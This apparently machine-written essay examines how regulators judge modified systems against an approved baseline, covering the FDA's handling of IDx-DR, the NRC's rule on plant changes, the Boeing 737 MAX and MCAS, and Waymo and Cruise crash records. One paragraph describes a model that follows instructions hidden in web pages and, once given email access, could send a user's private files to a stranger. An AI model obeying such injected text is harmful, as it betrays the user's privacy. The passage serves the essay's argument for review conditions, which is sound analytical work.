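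The company (IDx) and FDA therefore had to decide how accurate the software needed to be. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports targets of 85% for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the software catches) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of people without it whom the software correctly clears). The statistical test used lower thresholds. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, each with 97.5% confidence. IDx paid for the trial, and FDA advised on its design and targets.

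The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care clinics in 2017. The clinic staff who took the photographs had never done eye imaging and received four hours of training, which made the test more realistic than one with expert photographers. IDx could not change the software or see the results during the study, because an outside firm held both.

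Each participant also had a more thorough examination, in which certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional images of the retina and scanned its layers. Three expert readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's answers. The software therefore had to match a much better examination than most patients normally get.

The researchers could analyse results from 819 people. The software caught 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, both above the targets. The evidence was weaker for sensitivity than for specificity, as the table shows.

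| | Floor to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The trial ruled out a sensitivity below 75%, but the true figure could be a little below 85%. Forty participants had no usable expert grading. When the researchers assumed the software was wrong about all of them, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, still above the 75% floor but no longer above the 85% target. The software caught every case of the most severe forms of retinopathy.

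Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which eye specialists who examined patients directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading standard. IDx could have based a comparative claim on these figures, but the comparison would have been weak because the studies involved different patients. The trial instead tested the software against fixed thresholds.

### The special controls

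The FDA put IDx-DR in class II and wrote special controls for the new device type, retinal diagnostic software. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the agency's summary of its decision, lists them in full. Manufacturers must analyse the software's hazards, manage its cybersecurity, and test its accuracy under the expected conditions of use. They must also measure how much results vary between users and cameras, offer a training programme, and test whether the programme works.

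Several controls address the dangers of removing the clinician. A patient who gets a negative result might assume their eyes are healthy and skip a full examination, even though IDx-DR looks for only one disease. In the trial, it did not flag six people with an enlarged optic cup (the hollow at the centre of the optic disc), a possible sign of glaucoma. The researchers estimated that about two of the six had glaucoma. The label must therefore warn users not to screen for other conditions with the device and stress the need for follow-up care.

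Another control requires the manufacturer to write a protocol stating how large a technical change in later versions could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If a change to IDx-DR is that large, the manufacturer must submit a new 510(k). Rules for modifying nuclear plants and aircraft also have to separate changes that need a new review from those that do not.

The controls for the class require a manufacturer to report its software's sensitivity, but they set no minimum accuracy. The IDx-DR trial's targets of 85% and 82.5% therefore do not automatically apply to later products.

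### One assessment, many comparisons

Once FDA has classified a device through De Novo, later devices of the same type can use it as a predicate. According to Innolitics, the maker of IDx-DR used the 2018 original as the predicate for a modified version and relied on the original trial, arguing that the changes did not affect clinical performance. FDA cleared the modified version in June 2021. Innolitics reports that FDA cleared version 2.3 a year later as equivalent to the 2021 version. The maker had run the new software on data from the original trial and found a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%.

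The original trial thus supported three generations of the product. This continuity argument is stronger than most, because the first generation had passed an absolute assessment and the company could test later versions on the same patients' images.

Larger changes required new evidence. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes a successor that works with a handheld camera, which takes one picture per eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. Old images from a different camera could not have shown how well the new system and camera worked together, so the company ran a new trial at eight clinics in 2023, again with advice from FDA on the targets.

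Competitors could also enter the new class. In November 2022, FDA cleared AEYE-DS, another retinopathy detector, as substantially equivalent. Innolitics lists its acceptance criteria as a sensitivity above 82%, which is lower than IDx-DR's target, and a specificity above 87%, which is higher. In a trial with 531 participants, AEYE-DS achieved a sensitivity of about 93% and a specificity of about 91%. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports on three trials of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients.

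However, small losses can add up over a chain of comparisons. Suppose a detector starts with a sensitivity of 87% and reviewers accept each new version if it is no more than two percentage points worse than the last. The second successor could have a sensitivity of 83%, below the original target of 85%, and the fifth could have a sensitivity of 77%. Reviewers could prevent this by comparing every version with the first or by keeping the original target as a minimum. IDx-DR's reported accuracy has not fallen in this way.

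Reclassification can open the comparative route to types of device that originally required premarket approval. In March 2026, the FDA moved optical devices for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, from class III to class II (FDA, 2026). New devices of this type can now go through 510(k).

### How different is too different?

FDA rarely rejects a device at step 4. New intended uses account for only about 10% of findings that a device is not equivalent. Kessler and Phillips explain that almost any question can look new if it is specific enough, so the agency asks whether a device raises a new type of question. A new implant material usually passes, because reviewers have asked before whether a material is strong enough and safe in the body. But standard laboratory and animal tests may miss a problem that appears only in patients.

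FDA has not always applied this idea consistently. In 2005 it refused to treat a surgical suture made by the company Tepha as equivalent to existing sutures. The suture was made of an absorbable material that genetically modified bacteria produce. Tepha obtained a De Novo classification for the suture in 2007, then submitted a 510(k) for a surgical mesh made of the same material. The material was as new to meshes as it had been to sutures, but this time FDA did not reject the device for that reason.

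Tepha had listed five predicates for the mesh, including its own suture. Kessler and Phillips argue that a suture cannot properly be the predicate for a mesh, because the two have different uses, but that it made scientific sense to draw on what FDA had learned about the material. Under the 2014 guidance, the suture would fit better as a reference device. The case suggests that an absolute assessment of one product can be useful evidence for other types of product, although an assessment of a suture does not show how a mesh will behave under loads that a suture never bears.

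FDA was similarly flexible when blood and urine tests moved from hospital laboratories into people's homes. An untrained user is more likely than a hospital technician to take a bad sample or misread the result. The agency could have called home use a new intended use, but it kept these tests on the 510(k) route and asked manufacturers for data showing that the tests worked at home.

It can also be strict. Shapiro describes a company that wanted to compare its devices for extracting stem cells from fat with older devices that collected cells from blood and bone marrow. The company defined their shared purpose as collecting cells from tissue. FDA defined the purpose by the type of tissue, so the comparison failed, and a federal court deferred to the agency's judgement. The outcome depended on how finely the reviewers drew the categories, as with the earlier list of harm pathways.

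### Criticism and defence

The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, reviewed the 510(k) route at FDA's request and recommended in 2011 that the agency scrap it. It argued that comparing a new device with a previously cleared one could not establish that the new device was safe. Many class II devices had been on sale before the 1976 law, and nobody had systematically assessed their safety. A later device could therefore be equivalent to one that had never been systematically assessed. But the institute did not claim that any particular device was unsafe or that there was a public-health crisis.

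Shapiro replied that the criticism described the procedure in its early years. The 1976 law had left equivalence undefined, but in 1990 Congress wrote into law the definition FDA had since developed. By 2014, a submission could include thousands of pages of test data. Decades of use had also given doctors good evidence about the older devices. In a sample of 200 clearances, he found that the median predicate was less than four and a half years old, so most manufacturers were not comparing their products with devices from the 1970s. However, a recent predicate may itself have been cleared through a long chain of earlier ones, so its age does not fully resolve the institute's objection.

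The objection is much weaker against a chain that begins with De Novo. FDA examined IDx-DR's accuracy directly before anyone could use it as a predicate, so there is evidence that the baseline itself is acceptable, which many comparative claims lack. That evidence covers only the use and the dangers that FDA assessed, so it would not support a comparison for software that diagnosed a different eye disease or chose a treatment.

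Surgical mesh shows what can happen as a device's uses spread. FDA placed mesh in class II based on products that predated the 1976 law, such as hernia mesh. By 2010 it had cleared 547 mesh submissions, across almost every medical specialty. In 2014 it proposed moving mesh for transvaginal repair of pelvic organ prolapse into class III, which would require manufacturers to obtain premarket approval for products already on sale. Shapiro cites the proposal as proof that FDA can correct a classification when new evidence shows that a type of device is riskier than the agency had thought, but by 2014 surgeons had already implanted the mesh in patients.

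## Nuclear plants and the Boeing 737 MAX: changes that bring new kinds of accident

Owners and makers of complex machines keep changing them long after a regulator has approved the original. Nuclear plant owners replace worn-out controls over several decades, and an aircraft maker may sell new versions of one design for half a century. Regulators cannot repeat the original assessment for every change, so they compare the changed machine with the approved one and need a rule for deciding when that comparison is not enough. The US nuclear rule is based on whether a change could cause a new kind of accident. The aviation rule is based on which parts of the aircraft the change affects, and reviewers of the Boeing 737 MAX who followed it missed a fatal fault.

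### The nuclear rule

Every US nuclear plant has a safety analysis report that describes the plant and evaluates the accidents and equipment failures its designers considered. Under the rule 10 CFR 50.59, this report is the baseline for later changes. An operator may alter equipment or procedures described in the report without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), unless the change requires new technical specifications in the licence or meets any of eight criteria. In either case, the operator must first obtain a licence amendment. The table paraphrases the criteria from eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, using "known" for events the report has already evaluated.

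| | The change would | Allowed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | make a known accident more frequent | a minimal increase |
| 2 | make a known malfunction of important equipment more likely | a minimal increase |
| 3 | make the consequences of a known accident worse | a minimal increase |
| 4 | make the consequences of a known malfunction worse | a minimal increase |
| 5 | create the possibility of an accident "of a different type" | none |
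| 6 | create the possibility of a malfunction "with a different result" | none |
| 7 | exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | none |
| 8 | depart from the report's methods of analysis | only if the results are cautious or essentially the same, or the NRC has approved the new method for that use |

The first four criteria are comparisons that allow a small increase. If a pipe break becomes slightly more frequent, the plant still has pumps and procedures to deal with it and an estimate of its consequences. Criteria 5 and 6 allow no increase because the report contains nothing to compare with. Nobody has checked whether the plant's defences would work against an accident that isn't in the report, however unlikely that accident is. The FDA's test for medical devices also ends the comparison when a device poses a new danger, unless the danger is minor.

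The rule used to be stricter. The version that Federal Register (1998) quotes required approval if the probability or consequences of a known accident "may be increased" at all, or if a malfunction "of a different type" was possible. According to NRC (1999), the agency's staff proposed in 1998 to allow minimal increases and new types of malfunction whose results were not new. The final rule, in Federal Register (1999), still required approval for possible accidents of a "different type", but for malfunctions it required approval only if they could have a "different result".

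The change of wording affects which modifications need approval. Suppose the safety report already considers a pump that stops because a relay breaks. A new controller might stop the same pump through a software error, which is a new type of malfunction, but its result is already in the report. If one error could stop both the pump and its backup, and the report assumed that one of them would always run, the result is new and the operator needs approval.

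Small increases can still add up, as they can in a chain of medical devices, because the rule compares each change with the plant as already modified. The operator must keep a written evaluation of every change made without approval and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. Inspectors can therefore check the reasoning later.

### Digital controls

Software has caused most of the difficulty with the word "different". Plants have been replacing analogue controls with digital ones because spare parts for the old controls are hard to find and the new equipment can be more reliable. The new equipment can also fail in ways the original safety report did not cover. NRC staff listed several, including electromagnetic interference, poor control over the equipment used to modify software, and the use of the same software in redundant channels.

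Redundant channels are duplicate sets of equipment, installed so that one can do the job if another fails. If the channels share software, a single error can disable them all. In an invented example, two analogue channels each fail independently once in 1,000 demands, so both fail together once in a million. Their digital replacements each fail only once in 5,000 demands, but half of those failures come from a software error that disables both. Each channel is five times as reliable as before, yet both fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often. An engineer who compared only the individual channels would wrongly conclude that the plant had become safer.

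Digital equipment can also combine jobs that separate devices used to do, so one failure may disable two functions that the safety report treated as separate. In its guidance, NEI, the nuclear industry's trade association, tells operators to consider this as well as shared software faults.

Taken literally, criterion 6 would send many digital upgrades to the NRC, since nobody can prove that a shared software error is impossible. To deal with this, the NRC endorsed an industry guideline in 2002 that let operators disregard such an error if they concluded that the digital system's likelihood of failure was "sufficiently low". A later NRC presentation gives examples of features that support this conclusion, such as built-in fault detection, internal redundancy, and a design that limits the consequences of a failure.

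When operators applied the guideline to digital changes made without approval, NRC inspectors found inconsistencies in the engineering evaluations and in the reasons behind them. The agency responded in 2018 with *RIS 2002-22 Supplement*, which gives further guidance on how to write a "qualitative assessment" of a digital system. The supplement repeats the 2002 guideline's definition of "sufficiently low". Under that definition, a failure must be much less likely than the single failures that the safety report considers, and about as unlikely as the shared failures that the report leaves out, such as those from design flaws or calibration errors.

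So in practice, a criterion that allows no new possibility became a limit on likelihood. The limit is the level of risk that the original analysts thought too small to include, rather than a number, so it is only as good as their judgement. It is also hard to apply to software, because an undiscovered error has no known failure rate. Without such a limit, though, operators would need approval for upgrades that make a plant safer.

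The NRC now wants the rule to make more use of numerical risk estimates. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the agency unveiled a large package of changes on 1 July 2026. Under the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, an operator could use a computer model of the plant's risk to show that an increase under criterion 1 or 2 is minimal. The model would estimate how much the plant change raises the frequency of core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material. The NRC must already have accepted the model for another purpose, and the model must fully cover the plant change. The plant would also have to keep its safety margins and layers of defence.

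Criteria 5 and 6 would stay as they are, which is sensible because a risk model gives numbers only for the accidents it includes. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor rule finalised under the same presidential order.

### The 737 MAX and MCAS

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. A company with a new version of an approved aircraft can ask the FAA to amend the existing certificate instead of issuing a new one. Under the "changed product rule", 14 CFR 21.101, the new version must by default meet the latest edition of the safety regulations. The company may use an older edition if the change is not significant, if it does not affect the part in question, or if meeting the latest edition would be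 impractical or add little to safety.

This summary of the rule comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up the review after two 737 MAX crashes, with members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in 2012, and the FAA approved it in March 2017 as an amendment to the existing certificate. The aircraft's engines differed in size and position from those of earlier 737s, which affected how it handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing therefore designed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier versions. Boeing thus added a new capability to make the aircraft behave like its baseline.

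MCAS was software in the flight control computer. A sensor on the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots normally use the stabiliser to balance the aircraft for steady flight, but MCAS used it to change how heavy the control column felt. The review team said the regulations had never accounted for this use.

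The first version of MCAS was for sharp turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. Boeing's flight tests then showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall at low speed, so the company extended MCAS to cover that. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move it per activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. Christopher Hart, who chaired the review, wrote that a "relatively benign" system had become "much more aggressive".

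A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines one in March 2019. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports 346 deaths in total. In both accidents, a false angle-of-attack reading led MCAS to push the nose down. The first two safety issues in FAA (2021)'s conclusions are that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that it could reset and repeat its command. Each activation could move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees, but repeated activations could move it much further.

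### Why the review missed the danger

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and added that FAA staff had never doubted that the 737 MAX could be certified as a version of the older aircraft. The review criticized what the rule left out.

The rule focused the review on each change and the "areas affected by the change". The angle-of-attack sensing system fell outside the review because it was the same as on the previous 737 and neither MCAS nor any other change affected it. However, MCAS now relied on its readings. The sensor was as reliable as before, but its failures had become far more dangerous. A bad reading could set off false warnings on the old aircraft, and on the new one it could also make MCAS move the tail.

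This was harder to notice because Boeing had revised many documents from the previous model and presented each change separately, which scattered the description of MCAS across several of them. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, it did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment. The review team concluded that the FAA's technical staff could not have learned from the documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The FAA also received a summary of the hazard analysis too late to influence the design.

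Nobody had clearly marked MCAS as new, either. Boeing's 767 tanker already had a system with the same name, but the team thought the 737 version differed enough to count as new. The team believed that if the FAA's specialists had known the details, they would probably have asked for an issue paper, a formal document for settling unusual questions during certification. That would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

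Another weak point was Boeing's assumption that a crew would respond to a false activation of MCAS within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser just over one degree by then, and about 2.4 degrees after nine seconds. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The team found no studies to support it, and a NASA study of working airline pilots had found much slower responses, even to events they expected.

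Information about MCAS also disappeared from the draft flight crew manual during certification. The FAA board that decides what training pilots need was therefore not fully aware of the system.

The FAA had handed much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. It delegated about 40% of the certification plans at the start and more later. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated those as well. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, while the FAA office that supervised them had 45, including 24 engineers. The review team believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design, though it did not object to delegation itself, which is common around the world.

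### What has changed since

The team wanted the FAA to presume that a change affects the whole aircraft until the maker shows otherwise. They also wanted reviewers to consider "areas affecting a change", which would have included the unchanged sensor. They wanted makers to point out any change in what a system does as early as possible, whatever its initial hazard rating. That would have helped with MCAS, which looked fairly harmless at first. Because the guidance on when an aircraft needs a new certificate focused on large structural changes, they asked the FAA to extend it to software and crew tasks.

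Congress acted on several of these points in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Makers of large airliners must now tell the FAA about any system that operates a safety-critical flight control, or changes the aircraft's path or speed, without a command from the crew, including how the system works and how it can fail. The Act also required the FAA to start revising its process for reviewing design changes so that reviewers assess them in the context of the whole aircraft, but it did not rewrite the changed product rule itself.

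In August 2024 the FAA also issued new standards for assessing the safety of aircraft systems. An advisory group had recommended such an update in 2001, and the review team had urged the agency to speed it up. The 737 MAX returned to service in the United States after November 2020, with a version of MCAS that compares two angle-of-attack sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too high.

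The disclosure requirement is perhaps the most important of these changes for comparative claims. It applies to features that automatically control the flight path. Anyone can recognise such a feature, and the maker cannot avoid disclosing it by judging it minor or familiar.

### Who decides what is new

Operators use the nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.59, to work out whether they need approval at all, while the aviation rule, 14 CFR 21.101, determines which standards apply to an aircraft that has to be certified anyway. Despite this difference, the nuclear test of whether a malfunction could have a different result from any previously evaluated is useful for assessing MCAS. A malfunction of the angle-of-attack sensor could have a different result from any that Boeing had evaluated on the earlier aircraft, regardless of whether the sensor had changed or how often it failed. Under the aviation rule,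 the FAA relied on Boeing to describe what was new and what it affected.

The nuclear rule also relies on the operator's description, though less heavily. The operator carries out the evaluation and chooses which failures to consider, and an engineer who did not connect the sensor with MCAS would have answered the rule's question wrongly. The NRC's inspections of digital upgrades show that operators apply the criteria inconsistently. But the rule requires a written answer to a specific question, so an inspector can later find the mistake.

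AI developers can ask the same question about an old weakness in a new model. Suppose a model sometimes follows instructions hidden in web pages. If it can only write summaries, the result is a bad summary, but if the developer then gives it access to a user's email, it could send private files to a stranger. Testing whether the model sends ordinary emails correctly might not reveal the problem, because the weakness is in how it reads web pages, which has not changed. Conditions written for AI models can specify in advance that a change such as adding email access ends the comparison.

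### The cost of reviewing every change

Companies in both industries can reply that most changes are safe, and that fully reviewing each one would delay safety improvements. NEI's *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades* gives an example from two power stations near Charlotte, North Carolina. Operators there used to control the water level in the steam generators by hand at low power, which was tricky and sometimes caused the reactor to shut down. A digital upgrade that began in 2006 automated this. Waiting several years for approval would have meant several more years of avoidable shutdowns. However, the upgrade did not involve safety-related equipment, so it is easier to justify without a long review than a change to a reactor's emergency controls would be.

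The NRC makes a similar argument about methods of analysis. Operators currently need a licence amendment to adopt many newer and more accurate methods. This requirement can discourage them from adopting the methods, and it takes up engineers' time at both the operators and the NRC. The agency therefore proposes to relax criterion 8 for operators with an approved programme for checking their models.

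Aviation's record also supports the reply. Hart noted in 2019 that US airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years. Those airlines flew mostly successive versions of older designs. If every new version had to be certified from scratch, airlines might keep older aircraft for longer.

These are good reasons not to review every change in full, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review instead wanted the depth of assessment to match a change's effect on the whole aircraft. They are much weaker reasons not to ask a short screening question about new kinds of accident. A false alarm takes some engineering time and perhaps causes a delay, while the 737 MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months after 346 people died.

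Most changes are safe, but that is little evidence about any particular one, since Boeing and the FAA had treated MCAS as one of the safe ones. Asking whether a change is dangerous works only if somebody recognises the danger. Asking about something easier to observe, such as whether a system can act without a pilot's command, would catch more of the cases that nobody has thought through, but would also send more harmless changes to the regulator.

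## Driverless cars and other systems compared with the people they replace

When Boeing changed the 737, the FAA could compare the new version with earlier 737s. The first driverless taxis did a job no machine had done before, so developers and regulators compared them with human drivers. Police have recorded human crashes for decades, so this baseline draws on far more data than most AI developers have, but the data cover only the harms that human drivers cause.

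### Which human driver?

In 2017, a German government ethics commission proposed that authorities license automated vehicles only if the vehicles are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. It called this a "positive balance of risks", now usually called a positive risk balance. The commission accepted that some unavoidable risk may remain if the balance is clearly positive. This standard is close to the total reading of "no less safe", with human drivers as the predecessor.

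The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

The two standards can give different results because the average human record includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose attentive drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles, and impaired or distracted drivers, who cover a tenth of all miles, have 20. The average is 3.8. A driverless car with 3 has a positive risk balance even though it has more injury crashes per mile than attentive drivers do.

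Whether a car meets the British standard is harder to test with crash data, because nobody records how many miles attentive drivers cover. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gives a similar reason for comparing its crash rates with those of all drivers. Before releasing software, it also compares the car's ability to avoid collisions with that of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger.

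### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those an average human driver would have had over the same distance.

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

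| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals in the table come from a Poisson calculation that uses Waymo's published rates and treats the human benchmark as exact. The interval for serious-injury crashes is the widest because the rates imply that Waymo's cars had only about three, where average drivers would have had about 58.

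Independent researchers have found a similar pattern. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval 60–75%). Its rate of crashes with nonfatal injuries was 81% lower (68–89%). Some types of crash were too few for a useful comparison. Waymo had only three crashes with cyclists, for example, so its true rate of such crashes could have been anywhere from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times it.

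Some of the reduction in injuries has little to do with driving skill, because about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty and there were fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined more serious crashes across several driverless companies and found that someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. Among occupied driverless cars, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as crashes with injuries, and airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside.

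The reduction also varies by type of crash. According to Waymo, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected under the benchmark. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. The other driver is usually the one who fails to stop in a front-to-rear crash, so better software in the Waymo can prevent only some of them.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to analyse. The published crash rates therefore describe the fleet's history and provide little information about the latest update. Waymo uses a separate safety case, not these rates, to decide whether a new version is safe enough. The goal of that safety case is the "absence of unreasonable risk".

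### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers in their study areas were in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, average drivers would be in only about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

To show a lower death rate than human drivers at the usual 95% level, Waymo's cars would need to have been in no more than one fatal crash. If their true rate were half the human rate, they would have about a one-in-five chance of doing that well. So a halving of the death rate could easily go undetected over this mileage, though a rate several times the human one would probably show up.

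The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since many of the same crashes cause both. Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation of past human crashes cannot include deaths that only a driverless car would cause.

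### Cruise and the school buses

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked but struck her. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Some human drivers have also dragged people, often while fleeing, but few would do it while pulling over for safety.

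Cruise estimated in its recall notice that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is one serious-injury crash every 2.6 million miles. Even if the fault caused a crash every 10 million miles, a fleet that had halved all other serious crashes could have kept it and still had fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers.

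California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled 950 cars for a software fix, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. The case is an imperfect guide to how a regulator would respond to a new kind of failure alone, because officials were also reacting to the fact that Cruise had not been open about the dragging.

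Waymo's trouble with school buses is a clearer example. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing the road. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the software prioritized keeping out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 related citations between late September and mid-November 2025.

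NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 into whether Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses. Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November and told Axios that it believed they were now better than human drivers around school buses (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). But Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month after the update. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. Waymo's chief safety officer called the recall voluntary and promised further fixes, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025).

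The problem continued after the update. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin from January 2026. Land Line reports that in one case a Waymo stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

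In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix. Waymo responded that it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

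Waymo may have been right that its cars did better than people at stopping for school buses. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that Austin recorded thousands of illegal passes in one school year, the vast majority by human drivers. But there are far more human drivers, and nobody has published how often either group meets a stopped bus, so their violation rates can't be compared. Crash rates can't be used to compare them either, because they leave out cars that pass a bus without hitting a child.

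NHTSA acted without waiting for such a comparison, as American law allows for any defect that poses an unreasonable risk, whatever the fleet's overall crash rate. The UK's 2024 Act also requires a self-driving vehicle to have an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, a test that does not depend on crashes.

### Does a better total excuse a new kind of failure?

The best argument for accepting a new kind of harm when total harm falls starts from the people who were not hurt. On Waymo's figures, average human drivers would have had 55 more serious crashes over the same distance. If a new fault had caused ten serious injuries, taking the cars off the road until engineers fixed it would still have led to more injuries than it prevented. A person hurt by an unfamiliar software error is no more important than a person hurt by a drunk driver. A rule against any new kind of harm would also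 have kept airbags out of cars. Early airbags killed some children in front seats but saved many more people, and American regulators kept requiring airbags while pushing manufacturers towards less forceful designs.

The best argument against judging Waymo only by comparison with human drivers is that, once the company knows about the school-bus fault, a regulator is choosing between faulty cars and corrected ones. The corrected cars would save the same people without endangering children at bus stops, so the company's better record against human drivers is no reason to leave the fault in place.

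A new failure may also be a sign that the total is about to get worse. All of Waymo's affected cars ran software with the same priority, so the error could recur wherever they met a bus, whereas a person who misjudges a school bus does not pass the habit on to 3,000 other drivers. The past total is little help in judging a fault that came with a recent update, or one that will matter more when the fleet moves to a city with different roads.

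Another objection is that the new risk may fall unfairly on people who do not benefit, as when passengers get safer journeys but children crossing the road face a new danger. For unavoidable accidents, the German commission rejected offsetting victims against one another and said that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. It still allowed programming that reduces the overall number of injuries.

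The two arguments mostly concern different questions. A much better total is a good reason to keep the cars running while engineers work on a rare fault, as NHTSA let Waymo do, but not to tolerate a fault that the company could fix at reasonable cost. The total should matter less when nobody can estimate how often the new failure will happen or how bad it could be. Cruise could at least estimate a range for its fault. A developer whose system fails in a way nobody understands can't, so it doesn't know whether its total is better.

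This reasoning depends on reliable totals, which most companies do not provide. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no American rule requires companies to publish their driverless mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president said that the data system was not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

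### When nobody knows the right answer

Many people do work whose errors are much harder to count than crashes, such as scoring bids for government contracts. Lee and colleagues' pilot used 200 synthetic bids that had no correct scores. Pairs of one person and GPT-4o were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for pairs of people.

The team gave the system only the bid, the policy documents and the scoring rules. It did not train the system on past decisions, because that would have taught it to copy earlier reviewers' scores, a source of false agreement.

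The difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a bid in 200. If each bid counts as either consistent or inconsistent, chance could move the difference by about three points in either direction, so the AI could have made the process somewhat less consistent.

The team's 5% ceiling does not fix this, because it applied to the 2.8% rate, not to the difference between the two processes. A non-inferiority margin of 5 points on that difference would have been very loose, since it would have allowed the mixed pairs to be inconsistent on up to 8% of bids.

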